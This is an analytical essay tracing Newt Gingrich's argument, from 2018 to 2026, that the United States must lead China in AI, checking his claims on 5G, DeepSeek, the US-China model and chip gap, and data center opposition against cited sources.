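# Newt Gingrich's argument that the United States must win AI leadership over China

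## How Gingrich came to see AI as a contest with China, 2018 to 2024

Newt Gingrich, the Georgia Republican who served as Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1995 to 1999, argues that the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will hold the military and economic advantage over the rest, and that it must be the United States, not China. He has made versions of this argument since 2018. His columns appear at Fox News, in the Washington Times and the New York Sun, and on his own site, Gingrich 360. He also hosts a podcast, *Newt's World*, where he mostly asks the questions, so claims made there are often his guests' and not his own.

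Gingrich does not define AI leadership, which broadly means being ahead of other countries in AI. A country might have the best frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) or the most data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run those models. It might instead lead in adoption, meaning how widely businesses, government and the public use AI, or control the technical standards that everyone else builds to. A country can lead in one of these areas and trail in another. For example, a Chinese company that releases an open-weight model, one whose learned numbers anyone can download, run and change, may win users abroad while an American rival still has the better model. The policy debate also often refers to export controls, which are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China, and federal preemption, in which a national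 law overrides state laws on the same subject.

In a March 2018 column for Fox News, Gingrich traced his interest in technology to 1965, when he was an undergraduate at Emory University and began working with Pete Jensen, a computing pioneer, at what later became the Rich Computer Center at Georgia Tech. He later worked with Alvin and Heidi Toffler, the futurists behind *Future Shock* and *The Third Wave*, and he credits them with much of the thinking that led to the Contract with America, the Republican program of 1994. He took the word "glimmerings" from General Fred Franks, who ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, to describe developments that are not yet clear but might become important. He looked for them in nanotechnology and quantum computing from 2001, and in fracking from about 2007. By his own account, events proved him right about fracking and Barack Obama wrong. AI was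 therefore one of many technologies that Gingrich expected to bring sweeping change.

### Carnegie Mellon, March 2018

Gingrich wrote the column after visiting Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and most of it expresses wonder at the technology he saw. Researchers there showed him a voice analysis system that, combined with cellphones, might allow cheap remote diagnosis of nearly everyone in the world. He watched a surgical robot that could send heart patients home after one day instead of fourteen. He thought 3-D printing, robotics and reusable rockets would together transform space travel.

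His conclusions were mostly domestic as well. He argued that government would have to replace, not just reform, its entire purchasing system because new capabilities were arriving so fast. He also thought adult education needed rethinking, since AI would displace many traditional service jobs while creating better-paid ones. He added a few lines on safety the week a self-driving car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

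Gingrich discusses China in three sentences near the end. He wrote that the United States had to "invest heavily in artificial intelligence" to maintain its competitive and national security advantages against massive Chinese investment. He added that Chinese companies were working on a huge fleet of self-driving vehicles, and that "you can bet" they would use what they learned in military programs. The word "maintain" suggests that in 2018 he thought the United States was still ahead. He offered no evidence for the military claim, but it was a reasonable guess given what the Chinese government had published eight months earlier.

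That document was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the text in English. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some of its AI technologies were to be world-leading, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary center of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and acknowledged China's weaknesses, including a lack of original results in basic theory and core algorithms and a shortage of high-end chips.

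Two passages bear on what Gingrich later argued. One sets out a policy of civil-military integration, in which military and civilian researchers share resources and adapt each other's results for their own use. In the other, the drafters hope for systems that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable.

Some American analysts had reached Gingrich's conclusion before him. In 2017 Gregory Allen wrote in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* that the Chinese government had already set up joint military and commercial facilities for work on autonomous vehicles, where engineers might test a luxury car one week and a tank the next. He wanted a surge of money and attention like the one that followed Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Allen wrote that China had announced it would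 lead the world by 2025, but the Chinese plan sets that goal for 2030. The plan only states an intention, but together with the joint facilities it supports the more modest half of Gingrich's inference, that Chinese civilian work on self-driving would reach the army. He did not address whether that work would reach the army faster, or be more useful there, than American civilian work does at the Pentagon.

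### 5G and Huawei, 2019

After the 2018 column, Gingrich turned from AI to 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and to Huawei, the Shenzhen company that had become the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. In a Fox News op-ed early in 2019, which Townhall's *Speeding Up Our Spy-Free Smartphones* (2019) quotes at length, he wrote that dominating the wireless world would very soon be "tantamount to dominating the world". His podcast, *Newt's World*, started that February, and the launch notice, Podcast Business Journal's *Westwood One Adds Newt To The Roster* (2019), listed a planned episode on 5G. Gingrich ended up making two, which Gingrich 360 dates to March 17 and 24. In them, he and Rob Spalding, a retired Air Force brigadier general at the Hudson Institute, a policy group, discussed the global race to deploy 5G and the danger to national security if the United States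 moved slowly.

Gingrich argued, roughly, that whoever builds the networks first, and cheaply, shapes what later runs on them. In a passage that Asia Times (2019) quotes, he reasoned that if American companies built the infrastructure, American companies would also develop the technologies that use it. He also argued that whoever runs the networks can watch the people on them, a point he pressed in a report to Congress on May 6, 2019, "5G: America at a Tipping Point". Joshua Gregor, in *Alejandro Chafuen in Forbes*, quotes the report's opening scenario, a world "within a decade" in which Beijing monitors Americans' phones and Chinese authorities censor their search engines. Gingrich called that world "incredibly likely" if the United States stayed confused and disorganized.

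He had already taken the message abroad. An early April column, Fox News' *US and China race for 5G domination*, came out of six meetings in the Netherlands where he urged the Dutch to block Huawei and develop a European alternative. In the column, which does not mention AI, he called the situation the greatest American technological failure since Sputnik and warned that a Chinese-controlled internet might define the next half century.

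Gingrich blamed Washington for much of this, including a White House he normally supported. In late April he told Bloomberg, in *Gingrich Opens Rift With Trump on 5G*, that "we are losing to Huawei" and that the government was betting on the wrong airwaves. High frequencies carry a lot of data but fade within a few hundred yards, so a network that relies on them needs three or four times as many cell sites as 4G did. Lower frequencies reach farther, but the US military held many of the useful ones. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the secretary of defense, had also warned that month that the rest of the world was building on the lower frequencies and that the United States might end up without a global supply base. Members of the Federal Communications Commission from both parties shared the worry, though its chairman, Ajit Pai, rejected the charge that the agency favored high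 frequencies.

Gingrich's other, more contentious proposal was a privately funded wholesale network, with many carriers sharing the same spectrum, to bring prices down far enough to undercut Huawei's subsidized deals. Tom Power of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, answered that carriers already sold wholesale access and that the existing model had worked for years. A company called Rivada Networks hoped to build such a network, and the Republican strategist Karl Rove had registered to lobby for it. Gingrich told Bloomberg that he had no economic interest in the issue. By the end of May, when Fortune (2019) quoted him, he was a little kinder to the administration, saying it was making gradual progress. He still wanted one body to coordinate the effort because the country faced "a society on society competition" with China.

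*Trump vs. China* (Gingrich, 2019), written with Claire Christensen and published on October 22, 2019, covers topics including trade, theft, propaganda, the South China Sea and space. AI shares one of its seventeen chapters, "Big Data, AI, & E-Tyranny", which comes just before a chapter on crushing dissent. The title and placement suggest that the book treats AI mainly as a tool the Chinese state uses to surveil its own people, and less as a technology in which two countries are competing to lead. 5G has its own chapter, and the Asia Times reviewer counted 30 pages on it, compared with two perfunctory paragraphs praising Trump's tariffs. Another long and admiring review, The Federalist's *Newt Gingrich’s Essential Primer On The Challenges Of Communist China* (2019), picks out the 5G material as one of the book's sharpest arguments. Neither reviewer mentions AI, so it was probably not a central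 theme, though reviewers choose what interests them.

Both reviewers noticed how much of the book is about American failings. "It is not China's fault", Gingrich repeats, that 89 percent of Baltimore's eighth graders could not pass a math exam in 2017, or that American telecom companies had no global strategy for 5G during the eleven years Huawei spent building one. He allows that America's own "systems, habits, interest groups, and bureaucracies" may be a bigger problem than the Chinese threat. The Asia Times reviewer liked this part best and was less impressed by the rest. He thought the fear that China would overwhelm Western civilization was overwrought, since in his view China has never cared how other countries govern themselves. He also pointed out that Gingrich wants to revive American research but leaves out immigration policy, although American universities train too few engineers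 to staff that research.

Gingrich's technology argument in 2019 was mostly about networks and very little about AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, linked the two by describing 5G as the infrastructure that driverless cars, autonomous combat craft and robotic factories would all need (FPRI, 2020). It also quoted Gingrich calling China's lead in 5G the "biggest strategic disaster in U.S. history". His concern about 5G could therefore be read as partly a concern about AI, but the link is the institute's. Gingrich also used similar language about space travel, writing in a Fox News column from the same period that the country was potentially at a turning point that could determine its future and that of all humankind. His later claim that AI is the technology that decides everything calls for some care, because he had said nearly as much about wireless networks and space.

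### The gap from 2020 to 2023

No known column by Gingrich from 2020 to 2023 presents AI as a contest with China, though he publishes so much that one may well exist. The record for those years includes a debate about China in which AI was not the issue, and several podcasts about AI where China does not seem to be the main concern.

Gingrich debated the technology writer George Gilder at COSM, a technology conference, in 2021. Mind Matters' *Gingrich at COSM* (2021) reports that Gingrich called China "the preeminent threat to freedom on the planet" and put the odds that America would lose to it within 30 to 50 years at 50-50 or worse. He described Xi Jinping as building a very technologically advanced totalitarian society at home while extending Chinese power abroad. Gilder thought this way of talking was self-defeating. He said that trade with China had helped the American economy stay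 dominant, and that if Xi did extinguish freedom, China could not beat America's entrepreneurs. Gingrich also believes that free societies innovate better, so he needs another reason to expect even odds of defeat. The one he gave was that American institutions had become shortsighted and corrupt.

ChatGPT brought him back to AI. In spring 2023 he announced a series of podcasts on understanding it, beginning with Gingrich 360's *Episode 554*, an interview with Will Rinehart, a researcher at Utah State University. In *Episode 557* he talked to Stephen Marche, a journalist who had used AI programs to write 95 percent of a novella. That summer he asked Jay Obernolte, a California congressman with a master's degree in AI, what lawmakers should know about the subject, according to the listing on Podbean. He discussed regulation again with James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute in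 *Episode 622*, and with Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute in *Episode 688* the following spring. China does not appear in any of the five episode descriptions, though a guest may have raised it on air. Gingrich was also following China, and released an episode on Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's visit there at about the same time as the Obernolte interview, but the descriptions suggest he kept the two subjects separate.

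### Two columns in May 2024

Gingrich was still treating AI and China as separate subjects in May 2024, when he published two columns on AI within a few days. The first, which ran in The Washington Times (2024) on May 12, was about two revolutions, AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Gingrich described it as a theoretical system that would constantly learn and improve without being limited to one area, and that might outthink humans. He thought it was years away and advised waiting until it existed before trying to apply it. His examples of AI were air traffic control, the defenses of an aircraft carrier group, Israel's Iron Dome and the reading of medical scans. He did not mention chatbots, chips or data centers.

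He compared the moment to 1880, when nobody could have foreseen what electricity, chemistry and the internal combustion engine would do together. He warned that people's first instinct would be to use AI for marginal improvements to existing bureaucracies, when the real gains would come from redesigning systems around it. The obstacles he named were two American agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which he called obsolete, and the Food and Drug Administration, whose rules he thought would have made the polio vaccine trials of the 1950s inconceivable. He did not mention China, although the newspaper also carried a version of the column in a newsletter called Threat Status.

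The companion piece, *Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Gingrich, 2024), followed on May 14. In it, Gingrich explains that he had meant to write about how government might adopt AI, but decided this was exactly the wrong question. The full text on Gingrich 360 centers on a story from March 1942. The Army's Commandant of Cavalry, having studied the German blitzkrieg, told General George Marshall that he needed trucks to carry the horses to the edge of the battle so they would be fresh when they charged the tanks. Marshall thanked him, retired him that day and abolished his post. Gingrich concludes that government must adapt to AI, not the other way round. He then applies a test from the management writer Peter Drucker (if we weren't already doing this, would we start?) to the Pentagon, the intelligence services, the State Department and the local department of motor vehicles.

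Gingrich doesn't mention China in this column either. His story about an army preparing for the wrong war gave him an easy opening to bring in a foreign rival, but he brings in teachers' unions and education bureaucracies instead. Two pieces from one week are limited evidence, and Gingrich, who had been calling China the main threat to freedom for years, may have thought it went without saying. But he is very unlikely to have regarded the race with China as the main thing to tell readers about AI that spring.

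In March 2018 Gingrich presented AI as a marvel and China as one reason to spend money on it. Through 2019 he focused mainly on China, but the technology at stake was the wireless network. In May 2024 he presented AI as a reason to rebuild American government, without pointing to a rival. Dislike of bureaucracy is the only theme common to all three periods, from the procurement rules of 2018 to the cavalry story. He brought AI and China together again in a 2025 podcast episode on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and from then on he has treated the race itself as the argument.

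## Why he says losing would be decisive

In the summer of 2026 Gingrich put his case in its plainest form. His New York Sun column of August 2, *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race* (Gingrich, 2026), ran under a photograph of Xi Jinping opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The opening, which also appears on Gingrich 360, gets from the size of the change to the fate of the loser in a few sentences. As a set of steps, it goes roughly like this:

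1. AI will probably affect humanity as much as widespread electrification or the internet did.
2. AI feeds both military and economic power, so falling behind could threaten national security and weaken the economy.
3. The country that leads will control the next level of innovation, and will also set AI's direction over the next century.
4. China could be that country.

The comparison with electricity is the least contentious part of Gingrich's argument. He made much the same comparison in The Washington Times in May 2024 to argue for redesigning American institutions, and two years later he uses it to warn about China.

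Gingrich and Weisbrook (2007) had already linked technology to national power in *Adapt or Die*, writing that scientific and technological advances had turned America from a third-rate power into the unrivaled superpower within 200 years. Technology was necessary for that rise, but America also had a continental market, mass immigration and two oceans between it and its enemies, and two world wars wrecked most of its competitors. It's therefore hard to say how much of the rise technology explains.

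Gingrich's argument depends mostly on his claim about the next century. If it is true, nobody now alive would see a lost lead reversed, whereas otherwise a country that fell behind would be worse off for a while but could try to catch up. Gingrich asserts the claim in the opening without giving a mechanism, but he could use either of two. The first is that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will write the standards everyone else follows and gain economically and militarily from doing so, according to President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by American Global Strategies (2026). The second is that if AI systems can build better AI systems, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. In 2024, Gingrich described AGI as constantly self-improving, but he thought it was years away and did not connect it to China.

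Gingrich's comparisons of AI to the internet and electrification only partly support his argument. The internet is the stronger example, because Americans invented it, American companies still dominate it across much of the world, and American ideas about open networks shaped its early rules. But China was able to run a censored version with its own giant companies. Electrification is a weaker example, because Americans and Europeans developed it at about the same time, and no country went on to direct how the others used it.

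### The book and its reception

Gingrich wrote in the column that his next book explains the danger of falling behind. *America's Golden Age* (Gingrich, 2026) came out on October 20, but the publisher describes a much more optimistic book about the country's 300th birthday in 2076, after Trump's presidency and a series of technological breakthroughs have brought prosperity. In this future, AI, robotics and new materials remake manufacturing, small nuclear plants supply abundant power, and today's 20-year-olds live to 115. An earlier blurb also promised surging growth, lower inflation and higher wages.

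The publisher's blurb lists nuclear proliferation, war and political division among the things that could go wrong, but not China. Publishers write blurbs to sell books, so the omission is weak evidence of how much the book covers China. Still, the blurb would lead a reader to expect a country that has nearly won the century, not the one in danger of losing it that the column suggests. The two are consistent if the golden age depends on winning, and the blurb does say that Americans must plan for that age.

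The book's publisher called it an instant New York Times bestseller. Trump, Sean Hannity and Bret Baier endorsed it, and Mark Levin called it compelling. All four are Gingrich's friends and allies, and they praised the book for its optimism and its politics. Flanakin (2026) was more pessimistic in *Gingrich's 'Golden Age' Comes Crashing Down*, a column published at Townhall on November 8, a few days after the midterm elections. According to the column's summary, Gingrich warns that political division, "anti-innovation forces" and global challenges threaten the golden age. Two of those three threats are domestic, which is consistent with *Trump vs. China*, where he conceded that American failings might be the bigger problem.

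### What AI would do in a war

Gingrich discussed the military half of the argument at length in April 2026, when he interviewed Wynton Hall, the social media director of Breitbart News and author of *Code Red*, a book about the politics of AI. Hall made the strongest claims in the interview, Gingrich 360's *Episode 962*. He called AI a defining national security challenge, both a tool and a form of political power, and the discussion of AI warfare and battlefield dominance drew on his book. Gingrich's own remarks were narrower, covering Pentagon spending and attacks on systems civilians rely on, such as phones, GPS and cash machines.

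Gingrich's worry is more concrete than Hall's. A country whose phones and cash machines stop working is in serious trouble even if its military is superior and undamaged. He had also argued earlier, in Fox News' *NASA administrator on the future of space exploration*, that a country that mastered the region between the Earth and the moon could cripple GPS and missile-warning satellites.

This kind of attack doesn't fit the leadership argument very well, though. An attacker could shut down American cash machines without leading the United States in AI, as long as its AI was good enough and it found a weak point. Hall said that AI could empower mid-level countries and non-state actors. If he is right, an American lead over China would leave many other possible attackers, and a China that came second could still do a great deal of damage. The lead helps to the extent that American models can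 find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. That is a real advantage, but only if banks, phone companies and the Pentagon use the models for defense.

Battlefield dominance is a better argument for staying ahead, because a modest edge in spotting targets or breaking codes can matter a lot in a direct fight. But that edge depends on the technology soldiers have in hand, and a company's newest model may take years to reach them. Gingrich should be aware of this delay, because he has complained about slow Pentagon purchasing since his March 2018 column.

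### DeepSeek and what it means to win

The economic half of his argument dates to a February 2025 episode of *Newt's World* with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped write the AI Action Plan in the White House. DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less. Investors panicked, fearing that AI companies would need fewer chips from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models. According to *What Do We Win If We Beat China in the AI Race?* (Rice, 2026), Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

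Gingrich believed that DeepSeek had used a different design and much simpler chips. Many people thought something similar that week. Shapiro (2025), for example, wrote in *The Chinese Sputnik* that China had managed without a large supply of advanced Nvidia chips and seemed to have found a way to make AI radically cheaper.

Ball corrected him. DeepSeek's technical report, from December 2024, lists 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for the base model. The H800 was a version of the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, with slower connections between chips. Nvidia made it so that it could keep selling to China under American rules. DeepSeek used the same basic architecture as its American competitors, with some clever engineering to save computation, including a method that runs only a small part of the model for each word. The famous price of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not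 the earlier research and experiments.

The correction matters for the claim that China could take the lead. A very good Chinese engineering team got a lot out of a few thousand good chips, and more chips would have helped it. If the team had instead matched American models with primitive chips, the American advantage in chips would matter little.

Ball also objected that AI has no finish line comparable to the completion of a working atomic bomb in 1945. In his view, the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely. His example was Britain, which did much of the inventing, while America put British inventions to work at scale and ended up with the larger economy.

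Others have made the same case. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, cites the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, who says that China "is running a different kind of race", and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies diffusion, the spread of a new technology through an economy. The historian Philip Zelikow, in the Hoover Institution's *Why Nations Win or Lose the Technological Race* (2026), also points to the choices societies make about adopting powerful technologies.

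If Ball is right, a country could have the second-best models and still come out ahead, provided its factories, hospitals and offices used them sooner. There are two reasons not to agree with him entirely. In cybersecurity, having the best model a few months early may be worth more than having a decent one everywhere, because a single undiscovered flaw can give attackers access to thousands of systems. And if AI does come to improve itself quickly, the leaders might pull further ahead of everyone else. Past inventions such as Britain's steam engines would then be a poor guide, because they did not design better versions of themselves.

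Gingrich has reason to agree with Ball, since his story about the cavalry commandant who wanted trucks for his horses is about an army that had new technology and used it badly. But his August 2026 headline is about an "AI Development Race", and in a mid-2026 interview with Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute on Gingrich 360, he asked what America must do to "remain the global leader" in AI. He did not say whether that meant building the best models or using AI most widely.

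### Sputnik, the space race and the bomb

Like many people who talk about AI and China, Gingrich invokes the Cold War, but mostly when he talks about other technologies. He brought up Sputnik when discussing 5G in 2019, and warned in his space column that year that China was trying to overtake America as the dominant spacefaring nation. In mid-2020, he announced "the next great space race" in a piece for Fox News and said that in the long run no issue is more important than American leadership in space. His guest that week, the space consultant Charles Miller, told him that whoever dominates space will control Earth and dictate its culture and values. Gingrich returned to the subject in the summer of 2026 with NASA head Jared Isaacman in Gingrich 360's *Why America Must Win the New Space Race*.

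Gingrich calls the AI competition a "race" but prefers to compare AI with electricity and the internet. He does not seem to have compared it with Sputnik or the Manhattan Project, though he has made more than 960 podcast episodes and may have done so in one of them. Ball brought up the atomic bomb to say that AI is different from it.

Gingrich's argument about AI has the same structure as his earlier one about the space near the moon. He says the country that masters the new domain gets rich, gains military reach and writes the rules for everybody else. He made a similar argument about wireless networks in 2019. He could still be right about AI, since several technologies can matter at once, but the repetition is a reason to discount the word "century" somewhat.

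The 5G version of the argument can be roughly checked. Gingrich argued in 2019 that whoever built the networks would go on to develop the technologies that run on them. China then built far more 5G base stations than any other country, yet the strongest AI models are American. He could fairly reply that the United States and several allies shut Huawei out, partly because people like him warned about it. That would explain why Americans did not end up on Chinese networks, but not why Chinese companies failed to take the lead in AI with an enormous network at home.

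The language of racing also fits space better than AI. Isaacman pointed out that only a few areas at the moon's south pole have both water ice and continuous power. The first country to get there can occupy ground that later arrivals cannot have. Nothing in AI works quite like that, because an American model does not take a place that a Chinese model needs, and competitors can download an open-weight model the day it is published. Chips and electricity are scarce, but countries can make more of both.

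The Sputnik comparison fits DeepSeek poorly, despite Shapiro's title. In 1957 the Soviets launched the first artificial satellite. In January 2025 DeepSeek nearly matched what OpenAI had shown four months earlier, which was impressive and a little alarming but not a first. CSIS's *Will America Squander Its New Sputnik Moment?* makes the broader point that today's contest covers many technologies, from chips to biopharmaceuticals, and that several of them are harder to picture than a rocket. A country can respond to one satellite with one program, but the equivalent response to a technology that affects everything is much less clear.

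The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. Even the clearest technological victory of the last century, in a race that had a finish line, did not let the winner set the direction for a hundred years. The Cold War powers eventually agreed to limit their weapons. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees little sign of similar limits on AI and describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies. The second race complicates Gingrich's picture, because American companies would still be racing each other if China dropped out.

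### How far ahead the United States is

Even conservative writers who share Gingrich's fears disagree about whether China could take the lead, and the answer depends on what one counts. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reported in May that Chinese developers had closed the gap in recent months, often by highly suspicious means. The America First Policy Institute wrote in September that Beijing was doing everything it could to close the gap and that the United States and Europe should keep it open, which implies that a gap remained.

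The institute has the stronger argument on frontier models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. The apparent size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 used a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and found that the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one had shrunk from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. Those votes measure which answers people prefer in a chat, and can miss large differences on hard problems. The research group Epoch AI combined many tests into one index, and estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

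A seven-month lead is small enough that Gingrich's worry about losing it is reasonable. But it also counts against his claim that the leader controls the next level of innovation. If that were true, a follower should find it harder and harder to keep up, yet Chinese companies have kept up for three years. These comparisons cover only released models, so they would miss a larger lead inside the laboratories.

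Chips are a clearer American advantage. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and China has reasons not to disclose its own, so the true gap could be much smaller. The estimate also covers only the machines in place that year, and the America First Policy Institute says powerful chips are moving into China again.

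China, however, leads in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and has been adding capacity much faster. That total includes power for steel mills and air conditioners as well as data centers, so it indicates how much room China has to build, not how much AI it runs. Mind Matters reported that in 2021 Gingrich listed energy, along with pollution and water, among the problems China had made for itself, but energy now looks more like China's strongest advantage.

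Adoption is the hardest of these to compare. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 36 percent of the population. The same month, the Pew Research Center found that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The Chinese figure covers all generative AI products, while Pew's covers only ChatGPT, and neither distinguishes industrial use from everyday use. The figures don't suggest that China was far ahead, but both are old for this field.

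When Gingrich asked Chilson whether China could leapfrog the United States, Chilson said he expected America to lead in cutting-edge models for the foreseeable future. But he said China was building models that were "good enough" and deploying them at scale, and there was certainly a risk that it would work AI into its economy faster. He gave no figures for this. Faster adoption is still the most plausible way for China to come out ahead, and the United States could lose this way even if its models ranked first on every test.

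## What he wants government and companies to do

Gingrich's most detailed program for staying ahead of China is about data centers and has little to do with AI adoption. In his May 2026 Gingrich 360 column, *Helping China Win*, he wrote that no current crisis, including those in Ukraine, Iran and Cuba, was nearly as important as the American movement against data centers.

Gingrich argues that AI needs data centers, which residents, county boards and courts in the United States can stop a company from building. The Chinese government doesn't tolerate such protest, so construction there continues whatever Americans decide. Blocking data centers therefore slows only the American side, and China takes the lead. Gingrich compares this to signing a suicide pact, and he relies on a claim by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors that nobody can stop AI. He writes that almost none of the opponents realize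 what they are conceding, and he doesn't accuse them of wanting China to win.

Gingrich wants three things done immediately. Companies that plan to build data centers should spend several hundred million dollars persuading Americans that the country's survival depends on the centers. Each community's concerns should be identified and dealt with case by case, though he doesn't say who should do this. In the worst case, the federal government should sell some of its 640 million acres of land at commercial rates, so that China cannot "out-produce us".

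### Checking the figures

Gingrich uses four figures and names a source for only one, a Gallup poll. His figure of $2.59 trillion in announced American data center investment matches one from Industrial Info Resources, a firm that tracks construction projects. Levin (2026) reported in *Products for Data Centers Lead to Billions in U.S. Spending* that developers planned to start work on 2,966 data centers worth about that much between 2026 and 2030. The firm doubted that all of them would be built on schedule. By coincidence, Gartner (2026) had published the same number two days earlier as its forecast of all AI spending worldwide that year. Gingrich's description fits the construction figure, so he probably didn't confuse the two.

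Gingrich appears to be mistaken in saying that opponents have blocked $46 billion of data center projects. Data Center Watch's report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers May 2024 to March 2025, lists $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, meaning that the developers are still trying to get permission. More than half of the $46 billion is a single $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court. Counties or cities had already voted to approve at least two other delayed projects.

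$46 billion is about 1.8 percent of $2,590 billion, and the $18 billion that opponents did block is 0.7 percent. Neither ratio is a good measure, because the smaller sums date from 2024 and early 2025 and the $2,590 billion comes from plans for 2026 to 2030. But Gingrich himself cites the $46 billion and the $2,590 billion together, and a loss of that size doesn't threaten anybody's survival. If the American lead in computing power is anywhere near Epoch AI's estimate, losing 2 percent of a planned expansion would not change who is ahead.

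The trend in newer figures is a much better reason for alarm than the figure Gingrich chose. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published five days before a copy of the column was on Gingrich's site, reported that local opposition had blocked or stalled $156 billion of projects in 2025, or 6 percent of the $2.59 trillion pipeline. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* then counted about $130 billion more in three months. If that happened every quarter for five years, the total would reach $2.6 trillion, as much as the entire pipeline. That total almost certainly overstates the loss, since the count includes projects that may yet go ahead and could include the same investment twice when a developer moves to a nearby site.

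Egan (2026) reports in *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* that Industrial Info Resources was tracking about $3 trillion of planned projects by July. Developers had canceled or paused another $205 billion, or $250 billion according to a summary in the same article. That is roughly 7 or 8 percent of the plans. The firm did not blame opposition for all of these decisions, because turbines were scarce and chip prices had risen.

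Gingrich reports the Gallup result correctly. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a March 2026 Gallup survey, found that 71 percent opposed a data center where they live and barely a quarter favored one. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Majorities of every party opposed data centers, although Democrats felt more strongly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, 49 percent, in a survey that also ended in March, but that figure had risen to 61 percent by July.

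The 640 million acres is the usual estimate of all federal land, about 28 percent of the country. It includes national parks and much of Alaska, so it is a poor guide to how many usable sites there are.

### Whether a blocked project is a lost one

Gallup asked people about their own area, but a developer rejected in one town can try another. Tract's plan for Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, was the largest project on Data Center Watch's blocked list, accounting for $14 billion of the $18 billion. The developer withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the Buckeye area that August, this time with the mayor's support. Lichtenberg reports that residents in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later anyway.

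Opponents of data centers have also noticed that a project resisted in one place can move to another. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it would affect the same air and water. The institute concludes that only a national pause would work. Gingrich might cite the case as evidence that opponents really want to stop construction nationwide, but it also undercuts his claim that local refusals are handing China the lead, because the project only moved to another state.

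Lichtenberg writes that for the big companies, a blocked permit is "a routing problem, not a stop sign". In May the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending by six of them to $785 billion, and it considered the semiconductor shortage a more acute limit than local opposition. If chips are the main limit, most of those meant for a blocked building will end up in another one, and the country will lose time and money but not much computing power.

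That works only while there are other places to build. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had already paused construction of data centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year. Texas has more planned construction than any other state, and its voters elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. A long pause in Texas would be a much more serious obstacle than a few town bans. Gingrich's column has held up well as a political forecast.

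### Bills, water and consent

Opponents complain about power bills because a utility that builds new lines or power plants to serve a data center can spread the expense over everyone in its region, including households far from the site. "It doesn't go to the developer", one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said of the cost in a story that Fortune (2026) quotes. Water is the other common worry, because many data centers use it for cooling. Among the opponents Gallup questioned, 18 percent mentioned water and 18 percent energy, and others mentioned noise, traffic and lost farmland or open space.

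Many residents think a town should be able to refuse a large industrial site, whatever its national value. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. Conservatives often also object to the tax breaks for data centers. Data Center Watch found that 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans.

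Axios' *Let data reign* summarizes the fullest reply from Gingrich's side, a six-part case by the investor Gavin Baker. Newer buildings can recycle water or circulate it in a closed loop. Special electricity rates for very large users can make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need. In Quincy, Washington, data centers make up more than half of the local property-tax base. The Trump administration also points to a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* presents as a way to protect households from higher costs.

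These are decent answers to concerns about water and bills, provided somebody enforces them. Baker thinks the law should require water-saving systems in new projects, which in effect admits that the worry about water is reasonable. Gingrich's description of the attacks on data centers as "false and demagogic" is hard to reconcile with his own advice to understand communities' concerns. Neither man's argument offers much to residents who simply want a vote.

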